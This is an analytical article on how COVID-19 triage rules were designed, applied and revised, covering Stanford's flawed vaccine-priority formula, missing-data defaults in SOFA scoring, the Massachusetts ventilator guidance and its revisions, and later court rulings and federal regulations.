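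Disabled people raised a related objection, since ranking by survival can leave some of them with no chance of treatment. Pathak and colleagues cite the legal scholars Hellman and Nicholson, who proposed reserving some units for disabled patients and filling those units first. They preferred this order because the Americans with Disabilities Act promises equal opportunity, not superior opportunity. The reserve would keep disabled patients from being shut out, but would give them no extra units if they would already receive the reserved number without it.

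The effect of any design depends on who is actually treated. White's 2021 policy calls for an outside team to regularly review triage results for unintended gaps by race, income and disability. Schmidt, Roberts and Eneanya (2022), in *Sequential organ failure assessment, ventilator rationing and evolving triage guidance*, also called for monitoring and suggested six possible improvements to ventilator rules such as New Jersey's. At UPMC, Black patients did better in the lottery than they would have in an unweighted draw, and the gap appeared only in the record of who received the drug.

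## Data, automation and human judgement in applying the rules

UPMC's lottery favoured people from deprived areas, but Black patients lost the benefit afterwards, when staff tried to reach the winners. A triage rule can fail in the same way at any point between the formula and the patient, for example when a record is incomplete or when managers decide how far down the list the supply will reach. Most ventilator rules were never put into use. The clearest case of a formula that was used is Stanford Medicine's ranking of its own staff for COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020.

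### Stanford's vaccine formula

Stanford Medicine, a university health system in California, gave each employee a score between 0 and 3.48 to decide who would get its first 5,000 vaccine doses. A higher score meant an earlier dose, whereas under the ventilator rules a lower score meant higher priority. The fullest account is The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020), which draws on a slide that Stanford confirmed. The table below lists the variables, with details from BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020).

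| Category | What earned points |
|---|---|
| Employee | age, with points for workers over 65 and under 25 |
| Job | how common COVID-19 was in the worker's job role and department |
| Job | the share of tests that were positive in that role and department |
| Job | the role's share of all COVID-19 tests collected at Stanford |
| State guidance | the California Department of Public Health's vaccine guidelines |

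The Stanford Daily gives the maximum score but not the points for each variable, and Stanford declined to discuss the formula with the San Francisco Chronicle. Outsiders therefore had to infer how much age counted from the results.

The job variables measured infections and tests in whole groups of staff, not how often each worker treated patients with COVID-19. Infection counts include people who caught the virus at home, and they understate the danger to a team that has stayed healthy by wearing good masks. A role's share of all tests also depends on its size. If 2,000 nurses and 200 respiratory therapists each take one test, the nurses account for ten times as many tests, even if every worker faces the same risk. BigDATAwire noted that the first two job variables seem oddly similar. Counting nearly the same thing twice gives it extra weight.

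People wrote every rule in the formula, which used no machine learning. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to automated systems, lists the technique as machine learning but describes the tool as a rules-based formula.

### Why only seven residents qualified

Stanford had more than 1,300 residents and fellows, who are doctors still in training. It was asking them to cover extra intensive care shifts for an expected surge, but only seven were among the first 5,000 staff in line.

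Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020) reports one explanation, from an email that circulated among the residents. They rotate between units, so they had no assigned work location, and a blank location earned zero points. They also generally earned no points for age, because few doctors finish medical school before 26 and those points went only to younger or much older staff.

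Mary Leonard, who chairs Stanford's paediatrics department, emphasised age more. She wrote that the formula placed most residents and fellows within the first 10,000 doses, but that leaders had not realised almost none would be in the first 5,000. If so, residents and fellows held at least 640 of the next 5,000 places, about 13 per cent, compared with 0.14 per cent of the first 5,000. They were close in age and many had the same field blank, so their scores were probably close together. A cut-off tends to include or exclude nearly all of such a group.

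Stanford could have found the problem by testing its algorithm with the actual number of vaccine doses. Andrew Beam, a Harvard epidemiologist, told Ross and Brodwin (2020) about an easy way to do this, which they reported in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*. Staff could have entered their job, age and level of training into the tool before the release, and its designers would quickly have seen how few residents qualified.

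### Warnings before the release

The chief residents wrote to Stanford's leaders on Thursday 17 December, the day before the first vaccinations. They wrote that leaders had identified the error on Tuesday and decided not to revise the list. Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, declined to tell The Stanford Daily whether leaders had known of an error in the formula. He said the mistake was that staff had published lists meant for review, which people then took as final, and that corrections began on Thursday morning.

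These accounts differ on what leaders knew on Tuesday. After the protest, the leaders acknowledged in an email quoted in NHPR's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* that they "should have acted more swiftly to address the errors". The email supports the residents' complaint about delay but does not show when the leaders learned of the problem.

The Stanford Daily counted more than 200 residents and fellows at a protest at the hospital on Friday morning. Tim Morrison, who directed the ambulatory care team, told them that the algorithm "clearly didn't work". A neurology resident who helped organise the protest rejected this as an excuse, writing to NPR that people had made the algorithm and reviewed its results several times. If she was right, human review failed too. She also said that no department chair or chief resident had taken part in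 the decision, so there may have been no reviewer who would have noticed that the residents were missing.

Karen Hao, who investigated the formula for *MIT Technology Review*, also said in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021) that residents had no part in designing Stanford's ranking and that staff had no way to give feedback once it was in use.

### Preventing deaths or preventing infections

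Some of the dispute was about the formula's aim. Ross and Brodwin thought it was meant mainly to prevent deaths, which would explain the weight on age. A formula meant to prevent infections would put more weight on exposure. Their example is a 68-year-old senior doctor who usually treats patients in hospital but sees them by video during the pandemic. Age and job title both suggest high risk, but the doctor hardly meets anyone who is infected.

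A worker's risk of dying of COVID-19 is the chance of infection multiplied by the chance of dying if infected. Adding points can approximate this multiplication only if a very low chance of infection subtracts many points. Stanford's scores started at 0, so a safe job probably added few points but could not offset the points for age.

Correcting this error might not have put the residents first. Suppose, in round figures, that a 68-year-old doctor is 100 times as likely as a 29-year-old resident to die if infected, but the resident works on a COVID-19 ward and is 20 times as likely to catch the virus. The older doctor's risk of dying from COVID-19 is still five times as high, so a hospital that wanted only to prevent deaths among its staff would vaccinate the older doctor first.

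The residents' case is stronger if the hospital has other aims. Sharif Vakili, one of the protesters, argued that front-line workers have to stay healthy to manage the pandemic. Infected staff can also pass the virus to vulnerable patients. He added that a hospital administrator is no more likely to catch COVID-19 than a supermarket cashier, so being a health worker should not by itself earn someone an early dose. On this view, a 68-year-old administrator working from home has no better claim than any other 68-year-old.

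This objection also applies to national policy. Parker, Persad and Peek (2022) argued in *Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols* that the federal vaccine advisory committee violated its own principles by recommending overly broad priority for health care workers in the first phase. Stanford's formula then ranked people within that group.

### What Stanford did instead

The first replacement was a queue on the evening of the protest, where doses went to whoever turned up until supplies ran out and one resident waited 90 minutes, according to Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*, a reprint of the Chronicle's report. Some departments also made their own arrangements. The chair of surgery asked colleagues on the original list to give their places to residents who were treating patients, according to ProPublica's *Only Seven of Stanford's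 First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents*.

Stanford then asked department heads to list the people at highest risk. By Monday night, staff had vaccinated more than 600 residents and fellows. According to Leonard, division chiefs, associate chairs and education leaders decided that faculty members on the original list would wait until all the front-line residents and fellows had received a dose. The new method still counted age and health conditions, but it gave more weight to exposure, which it divided into three levels:

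- emergency departments, intensive care and COVID-19 units;
- lower-risk areas of the hospital;
- outpatient clinics and remote work.

The new method used information the formula had lacked, because a department head knows which residents are on the COVID-19 ward even if their records list no location. But a department head's list is harder to check than a formula, and someone could use it to favour friends or senior colleagues. Stanford set up a governance committee and a public dashboard, but a dashboard that shows only totals would not reveal favouritism.

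Other hospitals avoided the problem by using simpler rules. The ones Hao contacted mostly ranked staff by department alone. The University of California, San Francisco, put everyone who worked in its COVID-19 units and emergency rooms, including cleaners, in the same priority group, and assigned the first appointments by lottery. Just over half of the first 896 people vaccinated there were nurses and medical residents. Kaiser Permanente, a large hospital system, never considered an algorithm.

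Sehgal defended Stanford's choice of variables as similar to those at other hospitals. He noted that a formula weighted towards severe illness or hard-hit communities would give younger workers less priority, while one weighted towards direct care of COVID-19 patients would disadvantage someone else. Any set of weights disadvantages someone, but that doesn't explain the zero for a blank location, which reflected none of these aims.

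### When a value is missing

Hospitals that calculate SOFA scores from electronic records usually count a missing test as normal, which adds zero points. Because a lower score means higher priority, a missing test can move a patient up the list.

In March 2020, an ethics group at the University of Rochester Medical Center began turning New York's 2015 guideline into a procedure that staff could run. Herington and colleagues describe the resulting system. Every 30 minutes, software extracted data on all inpatients from the electronic records, including who was on a ventilator, for how long and with what SOFA score. It calculated the score by adding up the worst grade from the past 24 hours for each of six organ systems.

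The worst grades can come from different hours. A patient whose blood pressure collapses at 2 a.m. and recovers by dawn, and whose kidneys begin to fail that afternoon, gets points for both problems even though they never occurred together. A recovering patient keeps bad grades for up to 24 hours, which could count against them if staff reassess before the old values drop out.

A missing value can change the order of patients more. Suppose a patient's true SOFA score is 9, including 3 points for a bilirubin level of 7 that nobody has measured. The software gives the missing value 0 points and records a score of 6, which puts the patient in New York's red group instead of the yellow one, ahead of a fully tested patient with a score of 8.

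Herington and colleagues note that this default suits a shortage, when staff need scores quickly. It also protects patients from losing priority because their records are incomplete. But it gives an advantage to people who have had few tests, such as those who have just reached the emergency department. A doctor who knew the rule could help a patient by not ordering a test.

Missing values may partly explain the low scores in the Rochester data. The average score at the first intubation was below 4 for Black, White and Hispanic patients, although all of them were ill enough to need a ventilator. The software calculated those scores from the 24 hours before intubation, when some patients had probably only just arrived and some of their values may not have been recorded. The two highest grades in the lung row also require breathing support, which some patients would not yet have had.

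Even with this system, 320 of the 4,604 ventilator admissions (7 per cent) had no score for the first intubation. For another 332, the records did not show which score belonged to the first intubation and which to a later one. The researchers could leave these admissions out of their study, but a triage officer would still have had to rank the patients. Bedside staff would know which intubation was which, so the second problem would be less serious for them.

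A default can also distort a ranking when the data exist. *Using automated decision-making (ADM) to allocate Covid-19 vaccinations?* (2021) describes an appointment system that gave older people higher priority but assigned everyone under 80 a random value between 80 and 100. These younger people presumably qualified for other reasons and needed some place in the order. But if every value was equally likely, an 81-year-old would rank behind 95 per cent of them, and an 85-year-old behind 75 per cent.

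The table below compares the four ways of filling a gap.

| Rule | What the rule lacked | What filled the gap | Effect on priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, vaccines | a resident's work location | zero points | lower |
| Rochester, SOFA from records | a test result | a normal value, so zero points | the same or higher |
| Massachusetts, ventilators | any part of the priority score | the triage officer's estimate | depends on the officer |
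| Vaccine appointments | a priority value for people under 80 | a random value from 80 to 100 | higher than most people in their early eighties |

Of the four methods, only the Massachusetts one requires someone to think about the individual patient. It also allows the most inconsistency, because two officers can make different estimates from the same incomplete record.

Automation still has practical advantages. *Using automated decision-making (ADM) to allocate Covid-19 vaccinations?* describes the hope that digital tools could process more data, work faster and relieve staff in a crisis. Scoring patients by hand takes a lot of labour. Boston hospitals redeployed nurses to do it, and medical students scored patients every day at the Miami hospitals that Gershengorn and colleagues studied. By contrast, Rochester's software could update every inpatient's score 48 times a day.

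### The triage officer and the treating doctor

In its April 2020 rule, the Massachusetts Department of Public Health told hospitals to appoint doctors experienced in managing critically ill patients as triage officers. A triage team would support them, with at least one experienced nurse and an administrator who kept a database of priority scores and available equipment. The treating doctor could not decide who got a ventilator. The state wanted to make decisions more objective, spare doctors a conflict between the interests of one patient and those of the group, and reduce doctors' distress.

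The treating doctor still has influence after the roles are separated. Some SOFA points depend on the drugs the doctor has prescribed, and the triage team must consult the treating clinicians about whether a patient is improving. A doctor who wanted to protect a patient could describe the patient's prospects generously. The separation makes this harder, because someone with no bond with the patient checks the result and compares it with other patients' results.

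When a patient was refused care, the state expected both doctors to speak to the family. The treating doctor would explain how ill the patient was, and the triage officer would explain the decision and stress that the treating doctor had not made it.

Patients could lose the temporary ventilator that supported them during the assessment, which was meant to take no more than 90 minutes. If an ambulance crew put a patient on a ventilator and the patient's priority score was then above the hospital's cut-off, staff would withdraw the ventilator. The patient would not get the full trial of treatment that others did, and could not use the appeals process for withdrawals. Anyone the team refused would also receive no cardiopulmonary resuscitation.

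### Choosing the cut-off

A priority score ranks patients but doesn't determine how many of them will be treated. In Massachusetts, hospital leaders and the triage team would decide that twice a day by choosing which colour groups to treat, based partly on a forecast of arrivals over the next several days.

The forecast matters most when a hospital considers keeping a ventilator free. Suppose a patient who needs the last ventilator has a 56 per cent chance of surviving with it, and a patient with a 76 per cent chance might arrive soon. These are the Rochester survival rates for the middle and best SOFA bands. If anyone without a ventilator dies and only one of the two patients can use it, keeping it free saves more lives on average only if the second patient's chance of arriving is above 74 per cent (0.56 ÷ 0.76). The state allowed hospitals to keep ventilators free during high demand but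 gave no threshold.

Even if a hospital knew exactly how likely another patient was to arrive, it would face a moral question, because it would be refusing a patient already there in favour of one who might never come. Hospital leaders would make this choice under pressure, after the state had set and published the points.

The state argued that public trust required uniform rules across Massachusetts. But each hospital set its own cut-off, so a patient with 5 points could get intensive care at one hospital and be refused it at another nearby. The state planned to limit such differences by moving patients and supplies between regions, and asked hospitals to report a patient's priority score when requesting a transfer.

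### Reassessment and withdrawal

Patients who got intensive care received it for a trial period. The state suggested reassessing them after 72 hours and at least every 48 hours after that. The length of the trial would depend on the disease, and for a new disease, planners would set it as soon as they had data on the usual course.

Continued access to a ventilator depended more on judgement than initial access, which depended mostly on points. Patients who were improving kept the ventilator. If others were waiting, the team was to withdraw it from anyone whose condition had substantially worsened or who had shown "failure to progress" towards leaving intensive care. The state set no numerical threshold for either criterion. A patient who was stable but not improving could therefore keep the ventilator until someone else needed it. The team could also end a trial early after a sudden collapse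 or a major complication such as a massive stroke.

The rule applied to patients who were already in intensive care when the hospital activated it. Otherwise, someone who fell ill a day before the shortage could keep a ventilator indefinitely, while a patient with a much better chance went without.

### Appeals against the arithmetic

Families could appeal against a first refusal only by claiming that the officer had miscalculated the score. The triage team would then recalculate it. The state justified this limit on the grounds that a patient who needs a ventilator cannot wait for a hearing.

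Decisions to withdraw a ventilator came with broader rights of appeal. A patient, relative or clinician could appeal to a hospital committee and explain why they disagreed with the decision, but they could not object to the framework as a whole. The committee drew its members from senior hospital staff, such as the chief medical officer and legal counsel, and could include an off-duty triage officer. Three members could decide by majority vote, by telephone if necessary, and their decision was final. They had to act quickly enough not to harm patients waiting for the ventilator.

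Under these limits, the Stanford residents would have failed, because recalculating their scores from the same records would have produced the same zero for the blank location. They succeeded because they challenged the formula itself and could organise a protest within a day of learning the result, but a critically ill patient who has been refused a ventilator can do neither.

A family could notice a wrong blood test result or a missing diagnosis, but it could not know whether the score was systematically wrong for people like the patient. The Massachusetts committee was also supposed to review the triage process regularly, so it had a chance to find such errors. To do so, it had to look for patterns across patients, as researchers did when they tested SOFA for racial bias, and a small hospital might have too few patients for a pattern to be visible.

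### Where states declared a crisis

Most hospitals never had to use these procedures. Day, Guidry and colleagues wrote in *From Ventilators to Vaccines* (June 2020) that the virus had overwhelmed medical systems in only a few places, and that hospitals had not widely implemented their scarcity protocols.

Some states, including Arizona and Idaho, activated crisis standards after that. Activation let hospitals ration care, but it is not evidence that any of them used the score to do so. Arizona's health director said that no hospital there had. Idaho's declaration alone does not show whether anyone lost a ventilator under the state's rule.

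The available scores, such as those from Boston and Miami, come from hospitals that could still treat everyone, so they can't show whether a triage officer with one machine left would have followed the ranking or departed from it for a patient who seemed likely to recover. Researchers would need the score, the decision and the reason for any departure. Massachusetts required hospitals to record each triage decision in the patient's notes, so a real shortage there could have produced some of this evidence.

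Doctors also select patients without any crisis rule. Even during an emergency, Massachusetts told clinicians to withhold intensive care they would consider useless in normal times, so some patients would never have been scored. Ordinary judgement can also give weight to factors that a written rule excludes. For example, *Age and grit in prioritising intensive care* linked refusals to age.

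## How the rules were revised and who decided

Families in Massachusetts could ask a hospital to recheck a patient's score, but they could not appeal the rules for assigning points. Anyone who thought the rules were wrong had to persuade the state to change them. The state revised them twice in 2020, first 13 days after issuing them and again six months later.

### Who wrote the first version

In its revised text of 20 April, the Massachusetts Department of Public Health named the 16 people who had advised on the original rule, along with Monica Bharel, the public health commissioner who convened them. Thirteen of the 17 were doctors. The others were a clinical ethicist, a nurse who was executive director of Harvard Medical School's bioethics centre, a hospital chaplain and a hospital lawyer. Nobody on the list represented an organisation of patients, disabled people or older people. Medical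 advisers at the state's COVID-19 command centre reviewed the original rule, and Bharel approved it on 7 April.

According to *The Treatment of Disability under Crisis Standards*, the people who wrote the states' triage plans before the pandemic were mainly bioethicists and clinicians. Civil rights advocates had more urgent concerns, so marginalised communities had little part in the plans until COVID-19 caused shortages.

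### Objections in April

Two letters reached the governor, Charlie Baker, on 9 April. One came from Joe Kennedy III, a member of Congress, and Jon Santiago, a state representative who also worked as an emergency doctor in Boston. *Mass. lawmakers say the state’s ventilator, bed rationing guidelines prioritize whites* (2020), an article on Boston.com, reports that they thought the recommendations made sense in principle. But they objected that inequality leaves people of colour with more long-term illness and shorter lives, so those patients would rank lower even though the state forbade triage officers to consider race. They asked the state to abandon the points system.

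Early figures from Boston made the complaint more pressing. Black residents were 25 per cent of the city's population but 40.3 per cent of the confirmed cases in which the patient's race was known. Baker had already defended the guidance on 8 April, saying the state had a moral obligation to give doctors transparent guidelines. Officials also stressed that the guidance was voluntary and that hospitals had asked for it.

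Disability and health law groups led by the Center for Public Representation (2020) sent the other letter. They made nine requests, most with wording the state could add to its rule, and asked for an answer by noon on 13 April. They wanted triage officers to consider only survival to discharge, to ignore impairments that predated the illness unless these affected short-term survival, and to leave personal ventilators with their owners. They also wanted longer trials of treatment for people who recover slowly, and for hospitals to report to the state the age, race and disability of patients refused care.

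Hundreds of health workers then signed a letter objecting to the guidance. Justice in Aging (2020) wrote that it broke federal law on age, citing OCR's recent settlement with Alabama. On 14 April Representative Ayanna Pressley asked Baker to withdraw the guidance, objecting to its use of long-term illness (*Rep. Pressley Calls Governor Baker Rescind Crisis Care Standards*, 2020). Three days later she said he was open to doing so, according to WGBH News' *Pressley Says Baker Open To Rescinding State-Issued Guidelines For Rationing Ventilators* (2020). In the state senate, Sonia Chang-Díaz moved an amendment that would have required the health department to consult five named groups, including the NAACP and the Disability Law Center, and to publish new guidance by 24 April.

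### The revision of 20 April

The state published a new version on 20 April, replacing the points for "major" long-term conditions with points for likely death within five years and telling triage officers to add no points when the prognosis was uncertain. It adopted some of the disability groups' wording almost unchanged, including the sentence that no patient should lose access to life-saving treatment solely because of a disability. It also protected personal ventilators and acknowledged structural racism as a cause of poor health.

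Hospitals did not have to follow the guidance, but Bharel issued a binding order with it. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Order of the Commissioner of Public Health* (2020) required any hospital that activated crisis standards to notify the state first and give it access to records, whether the hospital used the state's rule or another one.

Other changes on 20 April attracted less notice. The first version had let each hospital define a tie for itself, but the new one counted only equal scores as ties. The state also kept its priority for vital workers and fixed its place among the tie-breakers, after age. But hospitals could now replace the state's points with another scoring system if it was similarly objective and fair.

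The state also redrew the colour groups at this point, moving patients with 3 points from red to orange. Red now covered scores of 1 and 2, and orange covered 3 to 5. The patients who moved had either a SOFA score of 10 to 12 and no serious long-term illness, or a SOFA score below 6 and a condition likely to kill them within five years.

The second group was worse off after a revision that critics had sought partly to help it. Under the 7 April rules, a patient with a low SOFA score and four years to live got 3 points and was in the red group. Under the 20 April rules, the same patient still got 3 points but was in the orange group, and so would go without intensive care in a severe shortage. A patient with nine years to live was better off, because the revision removed the 2 points for a major condition. The state gave no reason for moving the boundary between red and orange, and the critics'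 detailed response two days later doesn't mention the move.

### The dispute over five years

Lachlan Forrow, a doctor and ethicist on the committee, defended the five-year forecast in comments reported in *Guidance on how hospitals can ration ventilators during COVID-19 has been revised*. He said that without it, a patient with a terminal illness and a little more than a year to live would rank equally with someone who could expect 30 more years, which "just seemed wrong." Colin Killick, who ran the Disability Policy Consortium, called the revision a "genuine effort" to avoid bias, but doubted that emergency staff could estimate a lifespan in a crisis without falling back on stereotypes.

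Forrow's example assumes that the doctor knows both patients' prognoses, and Killick objects that the doctor won't know them. A planner could accept both points by counting only forecasts that doctors can make reliably, which is roughly the position the state reached in October.

On 22 April a coalition that included the ACLU of Massachusetts (2020) thanked the state for the changes and asked it to drop the five-year forecast and the age tie-breaker, and to publish data on triage decisions. It replied to Forrow's argument that five years is not a trivial time, since a person can see children or grandchildren grow up in it. It also quoted the American College of Physicians, which wanted hospitals to maximise the number of patients who recover and opposed counting life-years because it considered the practice biased against elderly and disabled people.

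The coalition believed the rule still broke federal law, but told the state that it would rather negotiate than complain to OCR. It asked the state to commit within ten days to scheduling a meeting. It wanted the changes in place by the summer so that hospitals could train staff before a second wave.

### From June to October

Bharel rescinded the state's order on crisis standards on 19 June, as cases fell. The Center for Public Representation and its partners kept pressing for changes, because hospitals could still use the standards in the next surge. Their letter of 30 June, written before a meeting with the state's health secretary, shows how much the negotiations depended on events elsewhere. Four days earlier, OCR had announced that Tennessee would consider only the risk of imminent death. California had made saving as many lives as possible its only goal and removed age as a tie-breaker.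 A draft from New Hampshire limited forecasts to one year.

The advisory group met again on 26 August. Fifteen of the original advisers stayed, and the two members from the health department left. The state added five people:

- Cheri Blauwet, a doctor who directed disability access at a network of rehabilitation hospitals;
- Deb Enos, chair of the Governor's Black Advisory Commission;
- Colin Killick, who had criticised the April revision in the press;
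- Alden Landry, an emergency doctor who directed health equity education at Harvard Medical School;
- Jennifer Lee-Rambharose, chair of the Massachusetts Statewide Independent Living Council.

Thirteen of the group's 20 members were doctors, and 15 had helped to write the rule under review. Three of the five newcomers worked on disability. None represented an organisation for older people, although the group met advocates for older people. The state posted a draft of more than 30 pages on 6 October and gave the public until 12 October to comment. It published the final version on 20 October.

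The table below compares the three versions, leaving out the points for limited prognosis and the cap on kidney points, which appear in earlier sections.

| | 7 April | 20 April | 20 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | save the most lives and the most life-years | save lives and life-years, looking no more than five years ahead | largely to save the most lives, with some priority for patients likely to live another year |
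| Red, orange and yellow groups | 1–3, 4–5, 6–8 | 1–2, 3–5, 6–8 | 1–2, 3–5, 6–8 |
| What counts as a tie | same score or same colour, as the hospital chooses | same score | same score |
| Tie-breakers, in order | age band, lottery | age band, vital work, lottery | chance of surviving the acute illness, under 18, lottery |
| Pregnancy past viability | 2 points off | 2 points off | 2 points off |
| Priority for vital workers | yes, of unstated size | yes | none |
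| Other scoring systems | not allowed | allowed if similarly objective and fair | not allowed |
| Grounds for withdrawing a ventilator when others are waiting | marked decline or failure to progress | marked decline or failure to progress | very poor chance of surviving the acute illness, if a high-priority patient is waiting |
| Monitoring by the state | review of hospitals' data after the crisis | access to records on request, and review after the crisis | hospitals also track results by race, language, disability and other traits, and report signs of inequity |

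In October the state changed the rules to let the triage team withdraw a ventilator only from patients whose chance of surviving had become very poor. This protects people whose disability slows their recovery, but a hospital would free fewer ventilators and refuse more new arrivals.

The same three patients as before show how the revisions affected the ranking. Patient A is 30 and has a SOFA score of 11. B is 72, with a SOFA score of 5 and a cancer likely to be fatal in about three years. C is 60, with a SOFA score of 5 and less than a year to live.

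| Patient | 7 April | 20 April | 20 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, red | 3, orange | 3, orange |
| B | 3, red | 3, orange | 1, red |
| C | 5, orange | 5, orange | 5, orange |
| Order | A, B, C | A, B, C | B, A, C |

The first revision did not change the patients' scores or their order, but it moved A and B out of the red group. A hospital that could treat only red patients would have admitted A and B on 7 April, none of the three on 20 April, and only B in October. Patients with lower scores would have taken their places. Critics argued mainly about points, but for these patients the new boundary had as large an effect as any of the points.

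### What the critics won

The state made many of the changes critics had sought. It dropped the five-year forecast, removed life-years as a main goal and stopped ranking adults by age band. It capped the kidney points and added detailed accommodations for disabled patients. It also required training in implicit bias and barred hospitals from pressing patients to sign do-not-resuscitate orders. Families could now challenge a mistake in applying the tie-breakers as well as a miscalculated score, but they still could not challenge the framework itself.

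They still used forecasts. In comments dated 12 October, the Center for Public Representation and its partners asked the state to remove the one-year forecast from the initial score, citing studies in which doctors had overestimated the likelihood of death within a year. If the state insisted on a forecast, they wanted it used only to break ties and only for patients clearly unlikely to live six months, the horizon doctors already use for hospice referrals. Under that proposal, C would have scored 1 point instead of 5 and tied with B. Because C had more than six months to live, C might then have won the ventilator by lottery, much as in New York.

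The coalition's position had moved along with the regulator's. On 9 April the disability groups wanted no forecast beyond discharge. On 22 April the coalition said it would accept a forecast of death within a year if the evidence was strong. The state adopted roughly that position in October, but by then OCR had settled with Utah and the coalition was asking for more.

Several smaller requests also failed. The coalition wanted the state to require diverse triage teams, but the state only asked hospitals to make every attempt at diversity. The coalition also wanted a statewide panel of specialists to advise on disabled, older and minority patients, but the state only recommended a review by a doctor with relevant expertise, if possible. The state never added age to the list of factors that triage officers must ignore, which included race and disability, though it restricted the use of age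 to individual prognosis and to the priority for under-18s.

The draft told reassessment teams to work, where possible, without knowing a patient's race, disability or income. The coalition objected to this "blinding" because ignoring these traits had allowed health disparities to persist. The state kept the instruction but also told hospitals to track results by race and disability. The two rules can work together, because the person scoring a patient and the person auditing the scores need different information. They do less for disabled patients, since a triage officer can't adjust a SOFA score for a disability without knowing about it.

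Vital workers lost their priority. In its *Comments Relative to Crisis Standards of Care Draft Planning Guidance*, the Massachusetts Medical Society, which represents more than 25,000 doctors and medical students, was concerned about this change because a shortage bad enough to activate the rule would also endanger the staff needed to end it. The society otherwise supported the changes, and suggested that predicting survival over six months, or only survival of the acute illness, might be better than predicting it over one year. On forecasting, the society's position was closer to that of the disability groups than the state's final rule was.

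In December the coalition published its own assessment, the Center for Public Representation's *CPR and Coalition Partners Secure Important Changes in Massachusetts’ Crisis Standards* (2020). The coalition was most disappointed by the one-year forecast and warned that the training and the diverse triage teams would depend on individual hospitals.

### Revision without a test

These arguments took place without evidence that would have settled some of them. The state reported no trial of any version on patients' records, so the committee could not say how many patients each change would move up or down in priority, or which ones. In October, the Medical Society asked for research into the SOFA score. By then, hospitals in the Beth Israel Lahey system had scored hundreds of intensive care patients under the April rules, and two members of the expanded group worked at Beth Israel Deaconess,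 part of that system. The results were not published until 2022.

Such a test could have been simple. Staff could have run the old and new rules over a few hundred past admissions and counted how many patients changed colour group, by race, age and disability. That would have shown the effect of moving patients with 3 points out of the red group, and how few people the kidney cap helps at each cut-off.

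An early test after publication raised a different doubt, that existing triage protocols may not significantly differentiate between COVID-19 patients who need intensive care (Rubin, Knipe and colleagues, 2021). Emily Rubin, the first author, was an intensive care doctor who had served on the committee throughout. The state had anticipated the problem, and wrote in October that many COVID-19 patients would have the same initial score. If so, the tie-breakers and the rules on withdrawal would decide more cases than the points that took up most of the correspondence.

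### Regulators, courts and public forums

Massachusetts changed its rule under public pressure and the possibility of a complaint to OCR. States that did face complaints generally limited their survival forecasts more. Tennessee, Utah and Arizona stopped considering survival beyond the short term, while Massachusetts kept its one-year forecast. Alabama's case closed about two weeks after disability groups filed it, but Arizona's took ten months.

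But a regulator can act only on the complaints it receives and the laws it enforces. In June 2020, the Center for Public Representation noted that OCR had not yet resolved any complaint about racial discrimination in crisis standards. The changes OCR announced in the disability cases include nothing like Massachusetts's kidney cap or its monitoring by race. Those came from legislators, health workers and disability groups pressing the same officials at once. But public pressure works best for people who are already organised. Disability groups had lawyers, draft wording and allies in other states, and they gained three of the five new seats.

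Courts played almost no part in the United States, where judges dismissed the challenge to New York's race-conscious drug guidance without ruling on its merits. The main constitutional ruling on triage came from Germany, where a group of disabled and chronically ill people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court in 2020 that parliament had left triage to the guidelines of medical societies. The court refused an emergency order that July but ruled for them in December 2021. The German constitution forbids disadvantaging anyone because of disability, and the court held that parliament had breached its duty to protect disabled people from this when intensive care is scarce. The court accepted ranking patients by their chance of surviving the current illness, but it saw a risk that doctors would treat a disability as a sign of poor prospects or count a shorter life expectancy against disabled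 patients.

Parliament responded with a law in late 2022. Doctors could consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival, not age, disability, frailty or quality of life. Two experienced specialists had to agree on each decision. The law also banned doctors from withdrawing treatment from one patient to give it to another with better prospects, which Massachusetts allowed in all three versions of its rules.

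Intensive care and emergency doctors then filed their own complaints, and the court struck the law down in a September 2025 decision, published that November. It found that the law interfered with doctors' professional freedom and that the federal parliament had no power to pass it. The federal government may legislate to contain infectious disease, but the court did not regard rules for distributing treatment during a pandemic as containment. Any binding rule would have to come from the sixteen federal states. The court had given disabled Germans a right that no American complainant obtained, but nearly four years later no federal statute put it into effect.

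Public deliberation starts earlier and involves people with no direct stake. New York held focus groups in 2011, and Maryland's planners spent years asking residents in organised forums which principles should guide ventilator allocation. Because these discussions took place before any emergency, participants had time to hear the arguments and nobody knew who would fall ill. The results still left the planners a lot of discretion. In both April versions, the Massachusetts Department of Public Health cited a 2014 study of the Maryland forums as support for breaking ties by age. Yet Maryland's own rule, as Herington and colleagues simulated it, breaks ties by lottery.

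The age tie-breaker also shows how consultation and advocacy can conflict. Participants in the forums had accepted favouring the young, but advocates for the people this would have harmed persuaded Massachusetts to remove the tie-breaker. A planner who gives the most weight to the general public's view would have kept it, but the state's decision fits the view that a minority's claim to equal treatment should not depend on a majority's preference.

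### Federal rules since 2024

OCR's settlements bound only the states that signed them, but in May 2024 HHS issued two regulations that apply to nearly every hospital in the country. The first, under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, forbids hospitals to deny or limit treatment because of stereotypes about a patient's disability, a judgement that the patient will burden others, or a belief that a disabled person's life is worth less. It also bars hospitals and states from limiting access to care with any measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. This rules out the usual form of quality-adjusted life-years, which Massachusetts had already barred.

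The regulation does not clearly settle the dispute over life expectancy. Using a forecast of death within a year gives a year of a disabled person's life the same value as anyone else's, so it is not a discount on the regulation's wording alone. A complainant would have to show that the forecast relied on stereotypes or unnecessarily screened out disabled people. Massachusetts's safeguards, which require individual evidence and the agreement of two doctors, seem designed to meet such a challenge.

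The second regulation, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, covers the scores themselves. It forbids discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", which include paper tables as well as software. Since May 2025, hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each.

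A hospital carrying out that duty to look for risky inputs would find a formula that adds points for age, and the drug-allocation scores that gave points for race. It would probably miss the best-documented error in triage, SOFA's overestimate of Black patients' risk, because SOFA has no input for race. Researchers found that error only by comparing predictions with deaths. The general ban on discrimination still covers SOFA, but a hospital could complete its search without making that comparison.

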